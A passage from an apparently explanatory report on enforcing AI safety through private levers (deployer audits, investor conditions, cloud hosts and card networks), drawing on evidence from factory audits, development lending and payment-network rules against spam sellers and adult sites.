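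About half the factories, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then back-checked the auditors by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than who the auditors were. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters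 cut theirs the most.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so its results can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of back-checks. A second engineer could also repeat the measurement, and the regulator had the power to punish factories. Neither would be true of an audit of whether a chatbot company has a "responsible culture".

Factory labour audits are closer to the case of a supplier and a deployer, because a private buyer sets the rules. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one auditing company in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit. These are correlations, and better-run factories may, for example,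 be more willing to pay for their own audits. The study also had no back-checks to show which reports were true. But the result for payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, in which researchers controlled who paid.

Even an accurate audit may change little. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, studied Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers and found that nearly 80% of those with repeated ratings had stayed the same or got worse. Locke also compared two Mexican clothing factories with similar audit scores. One, where managers had reorganised production with Nike's help, had much better pay and less forced overtime. In *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013), Locke concluded that codes and audits achieve little unless buyers also help suppliers fix the causes of violations. Buyers create some of those causes themselves, for example by changing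 orders late and forcing factories into overtime. A model supplier can similarly disrupt a toymaker by updating a model at short notice after the toymaker has finished testing the old one.

A certificate can also be worthless. In September 2012 more than 250 people died in a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, weeks after the factory received a certificate for meeting an international labour standard that covers workplace safety.

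### Terms that AI developers have accepted

In early 2026 the model suppliers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot inspection run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR reported privately to each company and then published one report on all four, much like a pooled audit.

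In the autumn, evaluators began working in the companies' offices. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they assess, and that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto its conclusions.

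These terms allow public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

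OpenAI has granted narrower access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one participant, the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

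OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report and can hear disputes that OpenAI's executives fail to settle. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of the deal.

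Suppliers could copy much of this into contracts with deployers, especially the rule that a company may withhold information but must disclose that it has done so. The weak point is that OpenAI chooses the evaluator. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 for a fuller assessment. Working without payment removes one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism.

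The evaluators also face a harder scientific problem than a toymaker's auditor would. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators can verify or disprove. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in effect replies that developers rarely make such claims, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might escape human control. Testing whether an app lets in a 14-year-old is much easier. The supplier can also write the claims into the contract, so that the auditor has something definite to check.

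### A clause for a companion chatbot

Suppose a supplier provides a model through its API to a company whose app lets adults chat with invented characters. The clause could include these tests, with illustrative pass marks:

| Safety item | What the auditor does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Tries to open 100 accounts as a 14-year-old who lies about being an adult | The app admits no more than 5 |
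| Signs that a user is a child | Mentions school and a 13th birthday in 100 chats on adult accounts | The app restricts the account or checks age again in at least 95 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Holds 475 long chats in which the user becomes suicidal | At most one chat in which the character encourages self-harm or offers no crisis contact |
| Complaints | Draws 50 serious complaints at random from the past year | A member of staff replied to at least 45 within three days |
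| Incident reports | Compares the complaints log with reports sent to the supplier | The supplier heard of every serious injury within 72 hours |
| Changes to the product | Checks each new model, filter and set of character instructions | A dated test result exists from before each release |

The supplier needs 475 chats because of the level of safety it wants to confirm. An app that fails in 1% of such chats has only about a 5% chance of passing the test, which allows at most one failure. An app that fails in 0.1% of chats passes about 92% of the time. A shorter test of 300 chats with no failures allowed would catch the less safe app equally often, but it would also reject the safer one about a quarter of the time. The auditor should write new scripts for each audit, since a company that has seen the old ones could tune its filters to pass them.

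An independent body would choose deployers for audit by lottery each year, and the supplier could order an extra audit after a serious injury. The body would assign each deployer an auditor from an approved list, never the same one twice in a row. The deployer could object to an auditor because of a security risk or a conflict of interest, but could not choose one. It would get ten working days' notice before the auditor reads its files and none before the auditor tests its app. The body would have a second auditor repeat a tenth of the tests. Every deployer would pay a fixed fee into a common fund.

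Most of the tests use invented users, so the auditor would rarely need to read real conversations. The deployer would remove names from the complaints before handing them over, and could ask the auditor to redact trade secrets from the published summary. The summary would include the result of every test and a statement of whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The supplier would receive the full report and could keep it for five years, regardless of the general confidentiality terms.

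A company that fails an audit should have to stop accepting new users until it passes a second one, and pay for both audits. If it only had to fix the problems within, say, 60 days, it could save money by skipping the safety work until an auditor caught it. Existing users, some of whom may be attached to their characters, would keep the service during repairs unless the danger was immediate. Refusing an audit would count as failing it.

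The deterrence model gives a rough idea of how many audits this would take. Suppose the supplier has 400 such customers, and the safety work costs each of them $200,000 a year. Suppose also that an audit costs $30,000 and catches 90% of companies that skipped the work, and that nobody else checks. If failing an audit would cost a company $1 million in lost growth and fees, the supplier has to audit at least 89 of the 400 each year. That costs about $2.7 million a year, or $6,700 per customer.

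But a company that could move to an open-weight model for $250,000 would do that rather than lose $1 million. The supplier could then threaten it with a loss of only $250,000, so it would have to audit 356 of its 400 customers every year. Each customer's share of the audit costs would rise to $26,700, almost as much as the toymaker in the earlier example pays for its model. Honest companies would then have a reason to leave as well.

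## Conditions set by investors

Before a deal, an investor can ask for a toymaker's test records and refuse to invest without them, so it doesn't need an audit clause to see them. Model suppliers and cloud hosts provide their services month by month and can stop at any time, but an investor may pay the full amount at once, after which it has only the rights it negotiated.

### Before and after the money arrives

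A deal usually begins with due diligence, in which the investor investigates the company. The two sides then sign a contract, the company meets any outstanding conditions, and the investor pays at the closing. The investor can set a safety condition at any of these stages.

| Instrument | Example for a toymaker | When it has force |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | The investor reads test results and complaints before deciding | Before signing |
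| Condition before closing | The toymaker must have working age checks before it receives any money | Between signing and payment |
| Staged payment | The investor holds back part of the money until an independent tester passes the toy | Until the last payment |
| Covenant | The toymaker promises to test every new model before release | After payment, if a breach carries a penalty |
| Information right | The toymaker sends the investor its incident reports every quarter | As long as the investor holds its shares |
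| Board seat | The investor's director asks about safety at each meeting | After payment, as one vote among several |
| Side letter | One investor may sell its shares back after a serious breach | After payment, for that investor only |
| Shareholder vote | Shareholders ask for a report on child safety | After payment, if enough of them agree |

Covenants work better for lenders than for shareholders. A lender can treat a broken covenant as a default and demand its money back, but a shareholder usually can't, and if it sues for damages, it takes money from a business it partly owns. A side letter, a private agreement between the company and one investor, can let that investor sell its shares back to the company, but a young company that has spent the money may be unable to buy them. A director from the investor's staff learns more than an outsider, but must act in the company's interest and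 may have to keep bad news confidential.

Suppose an investor agrees to put $10 million into a toymaker. It can withhold all of the money before closing, but if it then pays everything at once, it has nothing left to withhold. If it holds back $4 million until the toy passes an independent test, the toymaker has a strong reason to pass, but not to keep testing afterwards. Investors regain some influence when the company next needs money, as Embodied found when its lead investor pulled out.

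Competition weakens an investor's bargaining power even before it has paid. Suppose the toymaker will be worth $50 million once it has raised the $10 million. A strict investor asks for 20% of the shares and requires safety work that will cost $1 million over five years. The existing owners would keep 80% of a company worth $49 million, or $39.2 million. A rival requires no safety work but asks for 20.8% of the shares. The owners would then keep 79.2% of $50 million, or $39.6 million, so they do better with the rival even though it takes a larger share. The strict investor can win only if the safety work recovers part of its cost, for example by preventing lawsuits.

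An investor offering $500,000 of the $10 million has even less bargaining power, because the company can easily replace it. After closing, a majority of the investors can often waive rights that the whole group holds, so a small investor may lose its safety condition unless a side letter protects it.

### Venture firms' promises

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies with money from pension funds, universities and other large investors. In November 2023, 35 of these firms signed voluntary commitments on AI, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023). Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit coalition of investors and technology executives, wrote the commitments after consulting the US Commerce Department. The commitments called for start-ups to build internal support for responsible AI, be open about their systems, forecast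 risks and benefits, test their products, and keep improving them.

The group published a guide to running safety tests and organising a responsible AI team. Lauren Wagner, one of its advisers, told Fortune (2023) that large companies employ trust and safety teams but early-stage companies don't. The commitments had no legal force, so an investment firm could sign them and then fund a start-up that tested nothing without breaching a contract. The group's director hoped that founders and investors would hold one another to the commitments.

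Some investors objected even to this. Marc Andreessen wrote "Absolutely not," according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in the model-sharing site Civitai. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, from the newsletter Ben's Bites, mentions talk on X of a list of signatories that founders should avoid. There is no sign that a signatory lost a deal this way, but a founder with several offers could easily act on such a list.

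Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), written with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, looked for similar commitments at the ten largest venture firms that had invested in generative AI and at two start-up accelerators. Only three of the 12 publicly mentioned considering responsible technology when they invest, and only one said it checks for human rights problems beforehand. None answered the researchers' letters, so the count covers only public statements, and some may check without saying so.

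Investors' own answers suggest that many don't assess AI risks well. Reframe Venture, which works with venture firms on responsible investment, surveyed 56 venture investors with its partners between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Yet ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as "good", and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house. The organisers promote responsible AI, and investors who already care about it were probably more willing to answer, so the rest of the industry may well be worse.

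About half of those investors expected the subject to come up when they next raised money. The pension funds and others that supply the money can also set conditions, and they too have the most leverage before they commit it. For example, a pension fund could use a side letter to stop a venture firm from investing the fund's money in chatbot toys that nobody has independently tested. ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI* describes an earlier survey in which three in four such institutions were concerned about systemic risks from AI across the funds they invest in.

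### Shareholders in listed companies

An investor who buys shares on a stock exchange usually pays another shareholder, not the company, and so has no deal with the company to attach conditions to. The investor can still talk to the company, vote, or sell the shares.

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which in 2024 owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, in nearly 9,000 companies. In August 2023 it told those companies how it expected them to handle AI. *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations* (Morrison, 2023) lists three main expectations: boards should have the expertise to oversee AI, companies should be transparent and able to explain their systems, and they should manage the risks properly. These are requirements about companies' practices, but no contract binds companies to meet them. A year later the fund's governance chief,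 Carine Smith Ihenacho, said that companies still had a lot of competence to build, according to the Cyprus Mail (2024).

The fund can sell its shares in a company that falls short of its expectations. RTÉ reports that since 2025 the fund has used language models to screen every company on the day it enters the portfolio, looking for links to problems such as forced labour or fraud, and that it sold several holdings before other investors reacted. Selling protects the fund from a loss, but someone else then owns the shares and the company may carry on as before.

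Shareholder proposals on AI have mostly failed by wide margins. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 7.6% support on average, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024. The most popular, a request for Amazon to explain how data centres and AI would affect its climate targets, won 18.4%. A proposal to make the audit committee of Alphabet's board responsible for overseeing AI won 3.7%.

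Founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, so vote totals understate support among other shareholders. A proposal on the risks in how each company obtains AI training data won 10.2% at Meta and 12.3% at Alphabet. If the founders cast all their votes against it, at least 26% of the other votes at each company were in favour. But founder control doesn't explain every defeat. According to *Meta AGM Results*, a proposal on child safety and executive pay got 3.4%, or about 9% after the same adjustment. The AI proposal at IBM, which has no controlling founder, got 2.4%, Boardroom Alpha reports.

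Companies can also now keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission used to tell companies whether the staff agreed that a proposal could be left out, but largely stopped doing so for the 2026 season. Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, four of which still reached a vote, and seven in 2026, none of which reached a vote. Across the market, submissions fell from 951 to about 789, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

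Private persuasion has a better record. Dimson, Karakaş and Li, in *Active Ownership* (2015), studied 2,152 attempts by one large institutional investor to change how 613 US companies handled environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. The investor succeeded in 18% of these attempts, after a year and a half on average. Success was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and had the capacity to change, and working with other investors helped on environmental and social matters. After a success, the company's shares beat comparable ones by about 7% over a year, while failures cost shareholders nothing.

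The investor chose its own targets and judged its own successes, so a less experienced fund making a harder demand may succeed less than 18% of the time. The average engagement also took eighteen months, which is a long time in AI. Kumma went back on sale within weeks, and its maker could have changed its model several times in eighteen months.

### What the largest investors secured

The model developer Anthropic made an unusual amount of its investors' paperwork public when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries no vote on ordinary matters. Amazon and Google hold only shares of this kind, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Together they own 28% of Anthropic, but they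 couldn't vote for a safety resolution if someone proposed one. Anthropic also capped Google's stake at 15% by contract, Fortune (2026) reports.

These investors did use staged payments, but for commercial purposes. In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the contracts tie Google's money to revenue targets and Amazon's to computing capacity. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At the listing Google paid about $10 billion early, giving up the conditions on that part of its commitment.

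Broadcom's contract contains a penalty that a safety-minded lender could copy. The company agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for chip rent at 9% interest, but notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. A lender could similarly charge four percentage points more while a toymaker's safety tests were overdue. On a $1 million loan, that would add $40,000 a year, much less than the $200,000 the toymaker in the earlier example saves by skipping its safety work. The loan would have to exceed $5 million before the higher rate alone made the work worthwhile.

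None of the payment conditions in these accounts concerns safety. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, as US rules allow for confidential details that aren't material, so those parts could include a safety condition. But Anthropic itself created the safeguards in its published structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated mission against shareholders' profits, and it set up a trust with no financial interest in the company to elect most of its directors.

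Microsoft secured somewhat more from OpenAI. The terms that the two companies published in October 2025 were largely about money and technology: Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, and an independent panel was to verify any claim that it had. The main safety requirement came from an older arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve the companies' most capable models before release. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

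Investors' informal influence can be much greater than their formal rights. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no board seat, but several investors pushed for Altman's return rather than for an investigation of the board's complaint, and he was back within days. Microsoft then gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year.

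Public officials later obtained firmer safety terms than any OpenAI investor is known to have won. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its plan to restructure its business, which gave them leverage like that of an investor before closing. They accepted terms that require directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions and allow a safety committee of the non-profit parent to halt a model's release.

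### When the cloud host owns shares

A host that invests in its customer could use either the hosting contract or the investment contract to demand safe conduct, but it also has more to lose from enforcing them. Google has already had to defend its roles as host and investor in court over Character Technologies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called the conflicts "deep".

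Amazon has a financial reason not to suspend Anthropic for breaking its terms. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's stake at about $161 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, and the hosts keep a fee from those sales. If Amazon suspended Anthropic and the shares fell by 5%, Amazon would lose about $8 billion on its stake, not counting any lost spending or fees.

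The same conflict exists on a small scale. A host that earns $30,000 a year from a toymaker loses little by closing its account. But if the host also owns a tenth of the toymaker, a stake worth $5 million, and the closure would halve the company's value, the host would lose another $2.5 million. Ownership also gives the host a reason to prevent a scandal, which would reduce the value of its shares too. It will therefore probably favour quiet warnings and help with repairs, which may be better for children than a sudden cut-off. But if the company ignores the warnings, the host still has a strong reason to keep serving it.

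A host that competes with its customer could instead use a safety rule to hold back a rival. Zinner points out that a supplier's having contractual rights doesn't show that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. Hosts could reduce both risks by leaving suspension decisions to staff who have no part in the investment and by publishing the reasons for those decisions.

### Safety covenants in development finance

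Development lenders have attached safety conditions to private projects for decades. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, adopted eight Performance Standards in 2006, covering subjects such as working conditions, pollution, community safety and resettlement. Commercial banks apply much the same rules to large projects under the Equator Principles, which ten banks launched in 2003.

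A bank using the Equator Principles first sorts a project by risk. For the riskiest projects, the borrower must assess the likely harm to workers, neighbours and the environment, and an independent consultant reviews the assessment. If the project falls short, an action plan lists what the borrower must fix and by when. For instance, a power station that would discharge hot water into a fishing ground might have to install a cooling system before it opens.

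The loan agreement makes the plan a covenant, and the borrower reports on its progress at least once a year. If the borrower misses a deadline, the bank works with it on a remedy and allows a grace period. If the borrower still doesn't comply, the bank can declare a default, stop further payments and demand early repayment. This sequence is much more useful than a choice between a warning and a ban, because it gives the borrower a list of repairs and time to make them.

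Lenders often hesitate to withdraw support when a borrower breaks a loan's conditions. In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC) agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The agreement included an action plan and let IFC withdraw its support if the company, Coastal Gujarat Power, broke the agreement. IFC's watchdog later found that the company had not followed the plan and that IFC had supervised the company poorly. Local people sued IFC in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that IFC did not have absolute immunity, though lower courts later found it immune on narrower grounds.

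Paying in stages helped more in Honduras. IFC agreed in 2009 to lend $30 million to Dinant, a palm oil company, and paid half that year. After reports of killings in land disputes around Dinant's plantations, the watchdog criticised IFC for underestimating the danger. IFC withheld the remaining $15 million while it negotiated a stricter plan on security guards and land conflicts. But the harm that a proper check should have anticipated had already happened.

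These cases came from complaints, so they overrepresent failures. Banks report how many projects they screened under the Equator Principles but seldom what changed as a result, and there is little evidence of the projects that a bank improved before construction, so it is hard to say how often the covenants work. The procedure is sound, but it suits a borrower that needs a large loan for many years and has a site that a consultant can visit. A start-up, by contrast, may close its funding round in weeks and sell shares instead of borrowing.

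### Fiduciary duty, expertise and easier money

Some investors object that putting safety first could, if it lowers returns, breach their fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act for the people whose money they manage. This objection is weak when carelessness threatens the company itself. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A toymaker's directors could face a similar claim over what its toys say to children.

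The objection is stronger when the harm falls on other people. A venture fund with $5 million in a toymaker can lose no more than $5 million, however many children the toy harms, and it makes most of its profit from the few companies that grow fastest. A fund like Norway's owns stakes in companies across the economy, so it loses money when one company damages others. It can therefore treat safety as a financial matter in a way that a small venture firm may not. Nicolai Tangen, the Norwegian fund's chief executive, and Smith Ihenacho warn of "severe and uncharted risks" from AI both to companies and to the people their activities affect.

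Lack of expertise is easier to fix. A venture firm that backs 20 AI companies a year could pay for an independent test of each one. At $30,000 a test, this would cost $600,000 a year, or 6% of the annual fees of a $500 million fund that charges 2%. Smaller funds could share one test when they invest together.

The hardest problem is that companies can take money from investors who ask for less. In 2017 the Dutch bank ING sold its share of a loan for the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux opposed because it would pass near their reservation and water supply. Another lender took over the share, and the pipeline opened within months. In 2024 four of the largest US banks left the Equator Principles group, including Citigroup, one of its ten original members, although they said they would continue to manage the same risks. If large lenders find a shared standard inconvenient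 after two decades, venture firms competing for a popular start-up are unlikely to keep to a stricter one alone. Their conditions will have the most effect on a toymaker with only one offer. A toymaker that many investors want to fund may reach the most children, but it can choose an investor that asks nothing about safety.

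## What payment networks and banks show

A company can look for a new investor if it loses one, but it can hardly sell online in Western countries without Visa or Mastercard. The two card networks have used this power for decades to impose rules on millions of merchants, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### How a card network controls merchants

When someone buys a toy online, the shop sends the card number to its own bank. That bank asks the buyer's bank, through the card network, to approve the payment, and the money follows about a day later. The network deals with the banks and usually has no contract with the shop.

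The network therefore writes its rules for the banks, which must impose them on merchants by contract. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study of how sellers of counterfeit goods get paid, explains that if a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine the merchant's bank, increase the fines for further violations, and finally stop the bank from signing up merchants. Banks generally pass the fines on to the merchant. A bank also has to refund customers if a merchant disappears, so it has its own reason to choose merchants carefully. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has brought cases against payment processors for more than two decades over fraud by the merchants they served.

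Banks protect themselves by charging risky merchants more and holding back some of their revenue. A low-risk shop might pay under 2% of its sales in fees, and a high-risk one 10% or more. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A merchant with sales of $1 million a month may therefore have $600,000 held by its bank, and can lose it all if someone makes a credible complaint of crime.

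The networks look for problem merchants by counting chargebacks, which are payments that cardholders dispute. Under Mastercard's rules as of 2025, a merchant had excessive chargebacks if it received at least 100 in a month and they equalled at least 1.5% of the previous month's transactions. A shop with 10,000 sales in May would reach the limit with 150 chargebacks in June. Fines grew the longer a merchant stayed above the limit. Merchants can lower such a ratio by adding transactions that nobody will dispute. *Foreign Payment Processor CEO Settles With FTC*, by the law firm Manatt, describes a case in which the FTC alleged this tactic.

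A bank that drops a merchant for fraud, excessive chargebacks or breaking network rules puts it on a shared list called MATCH, which Mastercard runs. GoDaddy, which processes payments for small online shops, tells its customers that processors use the list to screen applicants. An entry usually lasts five years. Mastercard does not check whether the bank was right to add the merchant, so one bank's mistake can keep an honest merchant from accepting cards anywhere.

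Some payment network rules require merchants to follow specific practices. According to The Paypers' *Appearances can be deceiving, especially in marketing*, rules from April 2019 apply to merchants that offer a free trial of a physical product and then charge for it automatically. The merchant must ask for the customer's consent again after the trial ends and before charging them. The merchant's bank must register it as high-risk and monitor it. Anyone can test whether a merchant follows the consent rule by signing up for a trial.

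### How the AI chain compares

| Card payments | Closest AI equivalent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| One set of network rules for all member banks | Each developer's acceptable use policy | No private body above the developers can fine them for weak enforcement |
| The merchant's bank answers for the merchant | The reseller or cloud host that holds the deployer's account | It seldom has to pay for harm the deployer causes |
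| Chargeback limits | Flagged conversations as a share of traffic | A cardholder gets money back for complaining, but a worried parent gets nothing |
| Held-back revenue | A deposit from the deployer | The supplier never handles the deployer's sales |
| The MATCH list | A shared list of deployers that suppliers have cut off | Competition law may forbid it, and the deployer can use an open-weight model |

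A bank can hold back much more of a toymaker's money than a model supplier can on the same terms. A toymaker that sells 20,000 toys a year at $99 each takes in almost $2 million. If its bank held back 10% of that revenue for six months, the bank would have about $99,000 at any time. A model supplier that earned $30,000 a year from the toymaker and asked for a deposit on the same terms would hold $1,500. The supplier could demand $100,000 instead, but the toymaker would probably choose a cheaper supplier.

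Chargebacks would also be a poor measure of an AI product's safety. They show that customers are unhappy with a purchase, and a parent who never hears an AI toy tell a child where the knives are has no reason to dispute the payment. A supplier would have to base its limits on test results or serious complaints instead.

### Closing spammers' bank accounts

The best evidence that payment rules can work comes from research on spam. In 2011, researchers bought goods advertised in spam emails, such as medicines, fake watches and pirated software, and asked the card issuer which banks had received the money. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks.

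Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that shutting these banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and much spam sells nothing. The researchers were soon able to observe the effects of targeting sellers' bank accounts, because brand owners had begun making test purchases from counterfeit sellers and reporting them to the card networks, which traced each seller's bank and told it to act.

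McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders over two years with 40 organisations that ran such shops and paid spammers a commission. The 429 successful orders went through 30 banks. The researchers also learned when brand owners had complained about particular merchant accounts. Whenever an account went out of use, they checked where the seller's next payment went.

| After an account went out of use | With a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
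|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Seller used a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints therefore seem to have driven sellers to new banks much more often than they put them out of business. Moving was still expensive, since a seller could forfeit more than $1 million in withheld revenue. The brand owners did not choose their targets at random, so some of the difference may be due to which sellers they targeted.

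The results were stronger for pirated software. Of the 16 accounts with complaints, six closed and no further purchase succeeded, compared with eight of the 44 without complaints. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages also suggest that the complaints worked. One seller told its marketers that it was closing while it searched for a new bank, and someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in pirated software. A large software company had complained about every seller and then about each new account, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to accept these sellers. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicine sellers had more money.

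Sellers also found ways around the complaints. Some demanded photo identification or a scanned prescription to keep out test buyers, which drove away real customers too. Two software sellers stopped offering the complaining company's products but kept pirating other companies' products. Others lied to the network about what they sold. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. In 2010 about 10% of the medicine payments carried the wrong business category, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% did.

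A test purchase of an AI toy is just as cheap, but it reveals less. Testers can trace a card payment to a particular merchant account, but they can't tell whose model account a teddy bear uses by talking to it. The model supplier could find out by saying an unusual phrase to the toy and searching its own logs for that phrase, if it keeps logs. A consumer group would need the supplier's help to do this.

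### Weak results from security standards and identity checks

The card industry's closest equivalent to a broad safety requirement is its data security standard, PCI DSS, which the networks introduced in 2004. It requires merchants to protect card details, for example by encrypting them, limiting which staff can see them and testing systems regularly. The largest merchants need an annual assessment, and most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

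Verizon, which sells these assessments, reported that 55.4% of organisations were still fully compliant when it checked between annual reviews in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. One missing control counts as a failure, so many of the others were probably close to compliant. But these organisations knew the rules and had paid for help, and most had still lapsed in 2019 and 2020. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and two months later hackers began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its systems. A model supplier that relied on an annual certificate would also risk missing failures between reviews.

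Identity checks have a mixed record too. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies for clients in over 180 countries. Under international standards, such firms should verify who will own the company. In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

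The researchers varied the emails at random. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more careful, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them less likely to ask for documents. Some firms might have asked later, before completing the sale, so the study may overstate how many would have formed an anonymous company. Even so, the effect of money suggests that model suppliers may be least willing to question their highest-paying customers.

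Banks spend billions of dollars a year checking far more customers, but recover little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money worldwide, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated that authorities in the European Union confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what they recover.

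These estimates can be disputed because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. But even if the true total were half the usual estimate, the UN's figure would only rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. A stronger objection is that seizures are the wrong measure, because rules that recover little money may still prevent crime. Bank records also help police convict people, and the checks may make some criminals give up or pay more to launder their money.

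### Pornhub and Mastercard's rules for adult sites

In December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, whose parent company was then called MindGeek. Visa and Mastercard suspended payments within a week. Pornhub had just limited uploads to verified users. After the suspension, it removed all videos uploaded by unverified users, which made up most of its library. In 2022 a federal judge, Cormac Carney, wrote that Visa "quite literally did force MindGeek to operate differently" for a time, according to Fox Business' *Lawsuit accusing Pornhub parent Mindgeek of monetizing child pornography can move forward*.

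Mastercard responded to the episode with general rules that took effect in October 2021. An adult site's bank must certify that the site verifies the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in a video and keeps proof of their consent. The site must also review material before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven working days. These requirements all concern the site's practices, and they apply to lawful and careless sites alike.

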